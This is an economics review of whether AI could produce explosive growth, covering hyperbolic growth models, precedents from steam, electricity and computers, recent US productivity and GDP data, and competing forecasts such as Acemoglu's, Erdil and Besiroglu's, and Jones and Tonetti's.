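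In the fitted model, the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the model's equation is correct, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. For an economy as large as the world's in 2019, the fitted values imply growth of about 7% a year, more than twice the actual rate. Putting 3% growth and a b of 0.55 into the formula for T gives about 60 years, which moves the explosion from the 2040s to around 2080. The earlier date assumes that the slow growth of recent decades is temporary bad luck.

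Roodman tested his model for this kind of failure. He fitted it to the record up to 1700, ran it forward many times, and compared the results with what happened. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the runs. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, using all the earlier data each time, and output was again above the 90th percentile. At every date tested since 1990, output ranked low among the runs. Independent shocks would rarely produce so many consecutive surprises in the same direction.

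The Industrial Revolution was therefore a break even from the path of an equation designed to produce acceleration, and the slow growth of recent decades may be another. The method's projection for world population is a further reason for caution. It gives a median date of 2175 for the number of people to become infinite, although falling birth rates had already broken the pattern.

### How much the ancient figures can support

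In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, investigated where the early figures come from. Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seem to go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Estimates of output involve further guesswork. For dates before 1500 that lack a figure, Roodman assumed that income per person moved with population. His series therefore shows world income falling slightly after the Black Death, even though historians think survivors in Europe became richer.

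Roodman tested whether errors in the old figures mattered by raising or lowering them by their estimated uncertainty. His explosion date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But the test shifts the figures for neighbouring dates in the same direction, and an error in the figure for one important date could matter more.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defended the accelerating trend against Garfinkel, showed that the evidence for it depends heavily on the estimated size of the economy in the year 1. On the usual estimates, the economy grew about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. If it had grown at that pace since 10,000 BCE, it would have expanded 13,000-fold by the year 1. The estimates show only about a 50-fold expansion, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for the year 1 is too low, and the economy only doubled over the next 1,500 years, the same calculation gives about 100-fold,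 which is hard to distinguish from 50-fold with data this poor. Christiano accepted that the evidence for acceleration between the spread of farming and 1500 would then largely disappear.

Garfinkel also estimated b from the population figures up to 1700 and got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5. This excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman objected that any b above zero leads to infinity, so ruling out 1 doesn't rule out that result. He is right about the mathematics, but a range from below zero to nearly his own value of 0.55 doesn't establish whether growth was exponential or accelerating. Garfinkel also doesn't trust the underlying data enough to draw a strong conclusion either way.

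### One acceleration or many

Growth in income per person has certainly accelerated at least once, and we can show this without ancient statistics. The economist Lant Pritchett pointed out that people below some minimum income starve. Benjamin Jones uses this argument in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, and puts US income today at about 100 times the minimum. If income had always grown by 2% a year, it would have been at starvation level some 230 years ago, in the 1790s. People lived long before then, so growth in income per person must have been close to zero for nearly all of earlier history.

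Pritchett's argument can't show whether the change was a single step or the end of a long acceleration. Garfinkel leans towards a step. Before the change, nearly everyone farmed, energy came from muscles, wood and wind, and organised research barely existed. One account he cites, by the historian Robert Allen, is that expanding trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Growth between 1500 and 1800 also came partly from potatoes and maize from the Americas, a windfall that could look like part of a long-term acceleration.

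Christiano objected that having so many causes makes a sudden step harder to explain, because they would all have had to change together. He also found a smooth curve simpler than three separate eras, and a better match for the figures since 1500. Those figures are the most reliable, but they don't settle the disagreement, because a transition spread over three centuries would produce a similar shape. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, written in light of this debate, still described the long record as a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration.

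Whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps matters less for the forecast than whether it accelerated more than once. A smooth curve suggests that more acceleration is due, while a series of steps suggests that another is possible. Hanson's steps lead to faster growth than Roodman's curve for most of the forecast period. If there was only one step, with a cause that can't recur, the past contains no pattern to extend.

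Benjamin Jones also questioned the arithmetic that leads from history to 30%. Davidson had noted that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold increase would have precedents. But the ratio depends on ancient rates that nobody knows. If growth was once zero, it has already increased by an infinite factor. Jones argued that history firmly shows a gain of only about three percentage points, while going from 3% to 30% would take a gain of 27. Twenty-five years at 30% would make people about 700 times richer, whereas all of history has made Americans about 100 times richer than the starvation threshold.

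Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth in the same way. Growth had never risen by more than 0.3 points, and doubling the economy in 25 years would have seemed absurd. This rebuts the claim that 30% growth is impossible because it is unprecedented. But it doesn't support any particular growth rate, and it relies on the one case in which a bold forecast would have been right.

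### The slowdown since the 1960s

*1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), a Slate Star Codex blog post, plotted how long the world economy took to double at each date. For most of history the points fell along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero early this century, but doubling times have lengthened since the 1960s.

World output in 2019 was about seven times its level in 1965. With a b of 0.55, an economy seven times as large should grow almost three times as fast, yet growth fell by roughly a third or more, depending on the years compared. The economy has doubled nearly three times since 1965 and still grows more slowly than it did then. One argument in *Hyperbolic growth*, an online discussion, is that nothing like this has happened before, so the fastest growth may already be over.

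Roodman answers that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. In his series, output was flat from about 200 to 500 CE and shrank in the fourteenth century. Those pauses are a weaker precedent for the period since 1965 than they seem, because the hyperbolic equation links faster growth to a larger economy. The economy didn't get larger during those pauses, whereas since 1965 it has become far larger without growing faster.

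Slower population growth accounts for about a third of the decline in output growth between 1950–1973 and 1973–2019, and slower growth in income per person accounts for the rest. Some of the post-war surge came from countries rebuilding or catching up, which was bound to end. Part of the slowdown therefore occurred because rising output no longer speeds up population growth, and another part because an unusual boom ended.

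### How far each record can be extended

For the near future, Davidson preferred the 2% line, because its data are recent and good, but he gave the long record more weight for later decades. Before considering any theory of growth, he took a position he called the "ignorance story": growth has increased greatly in the past for reasons that economists only partly understand, so nobody should rule out another increase or count on one.

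Most economists are more confident than that. In the survey of long-run forecasts that Davidson found most useful, the experts expected income per person to grow by 2.1% a year on average until 2100, and each thought it at least 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. The organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and nothing earlier, and had not asked about AI. Their forecasts mostly extend the 2% record and provide little independent evidence that it will continue.

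The steady record can guide forecasts for the leading economies as long as growth depends on people. The long record is evidence against a natural rate of growth, since at least one large and lasting increase certainly occurred. It can't be used to predict when the next increase will come, because the equations that produce such dates already overestimate present growth. It also contains no growth rate close to 30% a year. The fastest year in Roodman's series is 1964, when world output grew by about 7%.

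## Steam, electricity and computers as precedents

The usual case for expecting AI to leave growth near 2% rests on earlier general-purpose technologies. It has three premises:

1. Steam power, electricity and computers each transformed production.
2. None of them kept the growth of income per person in the richest economies much above 2% a year for long.
3. AI is another technology of this kind.

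The conclusion is that AI won't keep growth much above 2% for long either. This is an argument from precedent, so even if its premises are true, its conclusion is only likely. How likely depends on how much the earlier technologies added to growth, how late they added it, and what caused the delay.

### Steam

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, measured steam's contribution to British growth and found almost none before 1830. Older accounts of the Industrial Revolution had described a surge in growth driven by steam. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but sixty years later water wheels still supplied as much power as steam. Even in 1870, almost half of all steam power was in mining and cotton mills.

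Crafts added up two effects. The first is that each worker had more steam equipment. He calculated how much this added to growth in output per worker by multiplying the growth of equipment per worker by the equipment's share of national income. Between 1870 and 1910 steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but income from steam engines was only 2.2% of national income, so the contribution was 3.9 × 0.022, or 0.09 percentage points a year. The second effect is that steam power became cheaper. Over the same forty years the real yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0. With 9.7 million horsepower in use, that saved about £38 million a year by 1910, or 1.8% of GDP. Spread over the forty years, this is 0.05 percentage points a year.

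The table shows the totals of the same two effects for railways alongside similar estimates for computers, software and telecoms equipment in the United States.

| Technology | Period | Points added to yearly growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computers, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
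| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam's contribution to growth peaked about 80 years after Watt's engine, and railways accounted for two-thirds of the contribution at that peak. Much of the delay came from the need for better engineering. Watt's engines ran at low pressure, and cotton mills could not use high-pressure engines profitably until the 1840s, when a new type of boiler became available. Switching to high pressure cut the coal needed for a given amount of power by about 60%.

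These estimates leave out spillovers, such as the gains from factories clustering in cities. Crafts thinks these spillovers were negligible before 1850 and perhaps much larger afterwards, so counting them could raise the estimates of steam's contribution after 1850 but would barely change the earlier ones.

### Electricity

The economic historian Paul David described a similar delay with electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s. In 1900, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. It took roughly another twenty years for motors to supply half of that power.

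Factory layout explains much of this. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long metal shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine. Many of the first owners to switch to electricity kept the shafts and belts and turned them with electric motors, so the work went on much as before.

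The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change from 1880 to 1930. Electric drive saved energy, but Devine thinks it mattered more that factories got more output from the same labour and capital. Without shafts overhead, an owner could build a light, single-storey factory, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one for repairs while the rest kept running.

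All this required a new building, and few owners would knock down a sound factory to get one. The best electric factories therefore appeared first in industries that were already expanding, such as tobacco and transport equipment. Elsewhere, owners who added motors to an old factory often kept the steam engine too. They had more capital for much the same output, which lowered their measured productivity. Architects and engineers also had to work out how to design electric factories. Productivity in American manufacturing accelerated sharply only after the First World War, about forty years after the first power stations.

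### Computers and Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US output per hour grew by only about 1.4% a year between 1974 and 1990, while offices filled with computers. David compared computers with electricity. In 1990 the microprocessor was about as old as the power station had been in 1900, so the productivity gains might still be to come.

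Growth in output per hour rose from 1.5% a year in 1991–1995 to 2.4% in 1996–2001, and economists usually date the surge from 1995 to 2004. Computers, software and telecoms equipment can account for all of the initial acceleration. Their contribution to growth rose by 0.92 percentage points between the two periods, while growth itself rose by 0.89.

Crafts thinks there was never much of a paradox. Computers were already adding 0.68 percentage points a year to growth when Solow made his remark, more than steam added at its peak. Part of the difference comes from how American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but computers' contribution would still be about 0.5 points without that adjustment. He suggests the real puzzle may be why people expected so much of computers.

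The surge then faded. Between 2007 and 2019 output per hour grew by 1.5% a year, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). One extra percentage point of growth for nine years leaves output per hour about 9% higher than it would have been. Americans kept that gain, but their economy returned to roughly its old growth rate.

### Investment that statisticians miss

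Redesigning a factory or an office is an investment, but official statistics don't count most of it as one. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that measured productivity therefore follows a J-curve after a new general-purpose technology arrives, dipping first and rising later.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who make 100 units of output a year. It moves five of them to reorganising the work around a new technology, writing software for internal use and training colleagues. Output falls to 95 with the same number of workers, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The five workers are producing something valuable, a better way of working, but the company doesn't sell it and statisticians don't count it.

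When the reorganisation is finished, all 100 workers return to production and make 110 units. Measured productivity is now 10% above where it started, and nearly 16% above its low point. The later figure slightly overstates productivity, because statisticians count the extra output but not the hidden asset that helps to produce it. Because they leave out such assets, they also understate productivity while firms are building them.

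This explains how a valuable technology can fail to raise measured productivity for years. But optimists can too easily use it to explain away weak figures. A company that reorganises for years around a useless technology has the same early dip, so weak productivity isn't evidence that a boom is coming. Only a later rise in productivity can distinguish the two cases.

The hidden investment is also hard to estimate. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson relied partly on share prices, reasoning that investors who pay far more for a company than its buildings and machines are worth must be paying for something else. This method could overestimate hidden investment during a stock-market boom, when investors may be paying too much for shares.

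### How well the premises hold

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, suggests that electricity, engines and semiconductors may have kept growth from slowing. This fits his older theory that ideas get harder to find. If growth would have fallen to 1% without electricity, electricity added a percentage point, even though the long-run average did not change.

If we subtract the contribution of computers from growth in American output per hour, about 0.7% a year remains in 1974–1990 and 1991–1995, and 0.6% in 1996–2001. Taken literally, these figures imply that productivity growth in the late 1990s would have been a quarter of what it was without computers. Crafts warns that such sums can't show what would have happened without the technology, because firms would have spent some of the money on other equipment. The growth lost would probably have been smaller, but a steady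 growth rate is clearly compatible with a technology having a large effect.

This does little to support predictions of explosive growth. AI may be the latest invention that keeps growth at 2%, which Jones calls pessimistic but possible. But he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

Steam doesn't fit the second premise well. When Watt built his engine, income per person in the leading economies was growing far more slowly than 2% a year, and its growth rose towards that rate over the next century or so. If steam caused that rise, one of the three precedents is a lasting acceleration, which supports the opposite conclusion. Crafts' estimates largely rule this out for the early decades. British GDP growth rose from 0.6% a year in 1760–1780 to 1.7% in 1780–1831, when steam was adding only about 0.02 percentage points. Steam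 therefore came too late to start modern growth, though it may have helped to sustain it.

Because there are so few cases, the choice of which to count also matters a great deal. Farming is about as good an example of a general-purpose technology as steam, and the world economy grew faster after farming spread. A sceptic can reasonably count only technologies from the industrial age, but this leaves out the clearest counterexample to the sceptic's view.

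People and firms have also taken up chatbots much faster than they took up earlier computing technologies, according to EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025). One reason is that most of them already had the computers, phones and internet connections they needed, whereas a factory in 1900 had to install wiring and motors to use electricity.

Whether the delays are getting shorter depends on when we start counting for computers. The delay was about 80 years for steam, about 40 for electricity and about 25 for computers, if we count from the microprocessor to the surge of the 1990s. If we count from the first electronic computers in the 1940s, the delay for computers was about 50 years and the trend disappears. The starting date for AI is also unclear, since we could count from research in the 1950s or from ChatGPT in 2022.

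Faster adoption could raise growth for a while even if the total gain is no larger. A 9% rise in output per hour adds about one percentage point a year to growth if it takes nine years, and nearly three if it takes three. But wider adoption does not necessarily raise output, since an employee who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails counts as a user just as much as one whose whole department has reorganised its work around AI. The first resembles the factory owner who bought a motor but kept the old shafts. EconoFact cites 2025 studies that found most businesses were not yet getting meaningful returns from their spending on AI.

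### Growth from building data centres

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output rose by about 1.1% in those three months, and the annual rate is what growth would be if that pace lasted a whole year. Quarterly rates vary a lot, and the rate in the last quarter of 2025 was only 0.2%.

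The first estimate for the third quarter had been 3.4%. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment, driven by AI construction and software. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that the first estimate showed investment in computers and related equipment growing at a rate of 37.4%.

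American GDP counts only what the country produces, so the part of this spending that goes on imports doesn't add to it. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion and spends $6 billion of that on imported chips and servers. Statisticians add $10 billion for investment and subtract $6 billion for imports, so GDP rises by $4 billion. Imports of AI-related goods surged in the third quarter. Rainey also reports that data centres crowded out home building, which fell at a rate of 3.3%.

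Construction adds to growth only while spending on it keeps rising. If spending on data centres made in America rises from 1% of GDP to 2% in a year, it adds about one percentage point to that year's growth. If it then stays at 2%, it adds almost nothing the next year, and if it falls back to 1%, it subtracts a point. EconoFact cites some estimates that AI investment contributed about one point of US growth in 2025. Such a contribution can be large even if the data centres turn out to be useless, because GDP counts the cost of building them. It reflects what investors expect from AI rather than what AI has done for its users.

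### Growth from using AI

If people produce more with AI, output per hour should rise. In American businesses outside farming, it was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That figure predates the upward revision to GDP, which will probably raise it by two or three tenths of a percentage point if estimates of hours worked stay the same.

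Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in 2007–2019 and close to the pace of the late 1990s. But the current period begins three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, and growth over the past year has been about the same as the average since 2019. AI may be contributing, but growth did not clearly accelerate when companies started using it.

Growth in output per hour reflects how efficiently a technology is produced as well as how useful it is to customers. In 1996–2001, 0.77 of the 1.79 points that computers added came from greater efficiency in making the equipment. If American producers of AI hardware and software are becoming more efficient in the same way, national productivity rises even before their customers benefit.

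Software is good for studying AI's effects on users, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

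With the full range of AI tools, developers recorded 180% more changes to their code. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people can install. The researchers attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. They also found that new apps had become more common in most of the four large app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them.

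The comparison isn't an experiment, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. The researchers found similar trends in the two groups before adoption, so this is less likely. They could not judge the quality of the software directly and did not cover most programs that companies write for their own use. Good new apps may also take longer than three months to find users.

The pattern resembles that of electric motors in steam-age factories. One step of the work has become far faster, while the steps around it have changed less. The data can't show whether this is a delay that will end once work is reorganised or a lasting limit. AI tools have also improved since the study.

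### The modest forecasts

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, has made the best-known low estimate of AI's effect. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, sets out its assumptions. AI can affect 20% of tasks in the US economy, and within ten years firms will find it profitable to use it for 23% of those. It will cut labour costs on these tasks by 27% on average. Labour makes up a little under three-fifths of total costs, so the gain in total factor productivity is:

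0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

This is 0.71% over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. Acemoglu thinks that may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Adjusting for this, he puts the figure below 0.53%.

The calculation is sound for small changes but very sensitive to its inputs. Doubling each of the first three numbers multiplies the result by eight, to 5.7% over ten years, or nearly 0.6 points a year. The 23% is especially doubtful because it comes from a study of image-recognition systems, not the AI now used to write code and reports.

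Cunningham also collected estimates from the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania), the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and the bank Goldman Sachs.

| Forecaster | Basis | Points added to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Tasks | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | Tasks | 0.15 |
| OECD | Tasks and links between industries | 0.25 to 0.6 |
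| Aghion and Bunel | Tasks | 0.68 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Computers and electricity | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | Tasks | Just under 1.5, after wide adoption |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because some refer to total factor productivity and others to output per hour, which usually rises more. Still, Aghion and Bunel's forecast from history is more than ten times as high as Acemoglu's. They took 0.8 percentage points from the American computer boom and 1.3 from the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s. Goldman Sachs noted that its figure was about as large as the boosts that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. The history of general-purpose technologies therefore suggests that AI would add about one percentage point to annual growth for a decade, which is far from explosive but well above the lowest forecasts.

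Current data can't show which of these forecasts is right. Productivity growth often varies by a percentage point or more from year to year for reasons unrelated to technology, which would hide an effect of 0.07 points and could hide one of 0.8. The software study is mixed evidence for Acemoglu's assumptions. If a developer publishes 30% more releases in the same time, the labour cost of each falls by about 23%, close to the 27% he assumes. But the much larger rise in coding activity suggests that savings could grow if AI took over more of the later stages of the work. His estimate would be hard to reconcile with growth in output per hour of 3% or more a year for several years, if that growth spread well beyond the companies that make AI and its equipment.

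## The argument that AI differs from every earlier technology

Steam engines, electric motors and computers took over some tasks, but people still did the rest. The argument for explosive growth starts from the premise that AI systems, with robots for physical work, will be able to do nearly every task people do, including research. A company that wants more workers could then buy machines instead of recruiting people, so the workforce would grow with investment rather than with births. More workers would produce more output, part of which would pay for more AI workers and research, so growth would speed up.

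This is the loop between people and ideas that Kremer described, with AI workers in place of people. The human loop broke when richer families chose to have fewer children, but a richer economy could keep buying AI workers.

### What changes when companies can buy workers

In the production function used earlier, Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, doubling capital K with the same number of workers L multiplies output by 2^0.3, an increase of about 23%. The next doubling takes twice as much investment and again adds only 23%, so investment alone cannot keep growth going for long.

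An economy that can buy AI workers can double labor (L) and capital (K) together. Output then doubles too, since 2^0.7 × 2^0.3 = 2. Economists call this constant returns to scale. The extra output can pay for the next doubling, so growth can continue at a steady rate even without new inventions.

Research increases the returns further. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the United States which implies that doubling research effort eventually multiplies total factor productivity by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Doubling workers, capital and research therefore multiplies output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. These increasing returns to scale make growth hyperbolic, because each doubling of inputs produces more than enough output to double them again.

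This result could hold even if some inputs stayed fixed. If doubling everything except research multiplies output by 2^β, growth accelerates whenever β + 0.32 exceeds 1, or β exceeds 0.68. Land and other inputs that nobody can manufacture could therefore account for almost a third of production without preventing the acceleration.

On the same figures, replacing researchers alone would not be enough. If AI did all the research but people still did everything else, doubling capital and research would multiply output by 2^(0.3 + 0.32), or 1.54. That is too little to double capital and research again, so growth would rise for a while and then fade. To prevent this, AI would also have to replace people in factories, in hospitals and on building sites, unless research became more than twice as effective at raising output as it has been so far.

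AI workers could produce explosive growth even if technology stood still, provided they were cheap. In a model without any inventions, Erdil and Besiroglu find that output grows by more than 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of income saved)^(10/7)

By a rough estimate, the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and that much computing costs about $15,000. At that price, the economy would need to save 20% of its income, which is normal for a Western country. If an AI worker cost $60,000, it would need to save 53%. Nobody knows how much computing an AI worker would need, and the $15,000 doesn't include a robot body.

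Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a shorter surge in growth. If AI took over a large share of tasks within about ten years, output could jump to a much higher level even if some work still required people. Growth might pass 30% a year during the jump and fall back afterwards.

### Regulation, energy and time

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and ask how severe each obstacle would have to be to keep growth below 30%. They take regulation seriously because training the largest AI systems requires data centres that governments can easily find. But governments also want the wealth and power that AI might bring, and the cost of training a system of any given ability keeps falling. They conclude that rules could delay explosive growth, but preventing it would probably take lasting cooperation between countries.

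They give less weight to physical limits. Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil worked, summarized the review in *Explosive Growth from AI*. According to the summary, energy use could grow 1,000-fold and cities could cover about 100 times as much land. That leaves room for explosive growth to begin but not to last, because energy use growing in step with output at 30% a year would rise 1,000-fold in about 26 years. The 1,000-fold figure also doesn't show how quickly people or robots could build the power stations.

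Automation might also be too slow. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that full automation could require up to about ten billion times as much computing as AI needs to have its first economic effects. Better chips and methods could close that gap in under forty years. They think that would still be fast enough, but they count the possibility that automation takes a century or more among the strongest objections.

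Companies may also be unable to trust AI systems to work as intended. If people therefore had to carry out or supervise a quarter of all tasks, and doing more of the other tasks could not make up for these, growth might never become explosive. Their estimate of roughly even odds of explosive growth this century is a judgement about which obstacles matter, not the result of a calculation.

### The weak-link reply

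Economists who doubt the argument usually think that some tasks will hold back the rest. Economists now call a task a weak link if it limits total output however cheap or abundant the other tasks become. For example, the space shuttle Challenger broke up after launch in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal, although thousands of more expensive parts worked properly. Kremer later built a theory of economic development on this idea.

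*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this reply. In its model, how strongly weak links limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is one or more, an unlimited supply of any one task makes total output infinite. If σ is between zero and one, tasks can partly replace each other, but output stays finite unless every task becomes unlimited.

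Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Nobody has measured substitution between tasks directly, so they rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the figure for tasks must be lower, because those studies also capture firms moving tasks from workers to machines.

Computers provide a second piece of evidence. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it got cheaper.

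### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti ask how much richer the United States would be if all the work that software does now became unlimited and everything else stayed the same. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP.

When σ is 0.5, for example, the economy works like a journey in several stages, where the total time is the sum of the times for each stage. If a stage that takes 2% of the time becomes instantaneous, the journey takes 98% as long, so average speed rises by only about 2% (1/0.98 ≈ 1.02).

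For other values, let k = (1 − σ)/σ. The model combines software X₁ and everything else X₂ as follows, where a₁ and a₂ are constants:

Y^(−k) = a₁ × X₁^(−k) + a₂ × X₂^(−k)

In a competitive market, the first term's share of the total equals software's share of income, s. When X₁ becomes infinite its term vanishes, which leaves 1 − s of the original total. Output is therefore multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

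The table applies this formula to software and to all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns a third of GDP.

| σ | Output multiplied by, if software (2%) is unlimited | Output multiplied by, if cognitive work (33%) is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
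| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 |

The values for 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 match those Jones and Tonetti report. At their preferred 0.3, they report 18% for cognitive work, but the formula gives 19%. Jones also reached 19% in a later article, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). In that article he assumed that cognitive work makes up half of all inputs, which gives 19% if σ is 0.2.

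The gains from unlimited software are small for most values of σ, but they reach 20% at 0.9 and become infinite at 1. The gains for cognitive work are more sensitive to σ, rising from 19% at 0.3 to 238% at 0.75, which is only slightly above the range in the studies.

The formula also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If half of all labour is cognitive and everyone who did it moved to the remaining human tasks, the labour available for those tasks would double. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by about 48% instead of 19%. That is still a modest gain from unlimited cognitive labour, and it assumes that displaced workers would be as productive in their new jobs as experienced workers, for example that a former accountant could match an experienced electrician.

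A more basic limitation is that the example assumes software gains no new uses. People who expect explosive growth think software will learn to do tasks that people now do, which would raise the relevant share of income from 2% towards 100%. The calculation can't show whether this will happen, but it shows that most of the benefit would come late, as software takes over the last tasks.

### How much automation added in the past

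To forecast how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks, Jones and Tonetti first measured how automation has affected American growth since 1950. They divided the economy into tasks, each of which a firm does with people or machines, whichever is cheaper.

A firm gains almost nothing at the moment it switches. A farmer who replaces hired hands with a tractor when both cost the same is no better off that day. The gain comes later, because tractors keep improving much faster than hired hands do. Growth in total factor productivity is therefore:

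baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement in machines − improvement in people)

Baseline growth here includes people's own improvement at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, baseline growth was −0.1% a year, and machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Total growth was therefore −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year, and nearly all of it came from the machines' faster improvement.

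Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if firms had never given machines any task that people still did in 1950. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did, but the tasks left to people would have limited total output, and at least 87% of productivity growth would not have happened.

To get these results, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks firms automate next use, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to do well at things people find hard, such as chess or long calculations, and badly at walking or handling objects. If firms had automated tasks that used little labour, machines would account for less of past growth.

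Jones and Tonetti also needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. No official statistics record this, so they had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in different years. It estimated that machines did a third of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation was really only half as fast, the lower bound on the estimated gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, so the gap could be large or close to zero.

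The estimates have changed between drafts. The February draft put the gap at 5 points or more, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). The March draft puts it at 3 points or more across all the industries studied. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk on the earlier draft, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

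### Slow explosions

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add feedback between automation and research to their model. Machines help produce ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti run the model with two speeds of improvement.

In the first version, machines improve relative to people at the rate seen across private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. Part of this rise comes from the assumption that an unexplained drag on productivity, now 0.6 percentage points a year, gradually disappears.

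In the second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's May 2026 slides have a slightly faster version, with growth of 13% in 2040. He concludes that growth could explode, but slowly.

Jones and Tonetti therefore disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu less than their paper's title suggests. Both pairs think growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task. This happens even in the slow version, though not this century. If 3% of tasks always needed people, growth would eventually fall to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. The slow version follows almost the same path for 75 years in both cases, so we could not tell from decades of ordinary growth whether growth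 would later explode or fall.

The fast version's simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, but American output per hour has grown by only about 2.2% a year since late 2019. Machines throughout the economy may still start to improve as fast as computers have, but they had not done so by 2020.

Weak links would not rule out a surge in growth either. If machines could do unlimited amounts of 95% of tasks and people still had to do the other 5%, output would rise by a factor of 20^(0.3/0.7), or 3.6, under the model's formula. If that increase took forty years, it would add about 3% a year to growth. If it took five years, growth would be 29% a year and then slow.

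### Aiming at the bottlenecks

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds the measurement of past automation reasonable but thinks the model contains nothing specific to AI. His first objection is that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct their research at whichever task was holding up production, because removing that bottleneck would earn the most. But companies have always had this incentive, so the historical record already reflects it. For this objection to set AI apart, AI would have to make bottlenecks easier to remove than they were before.

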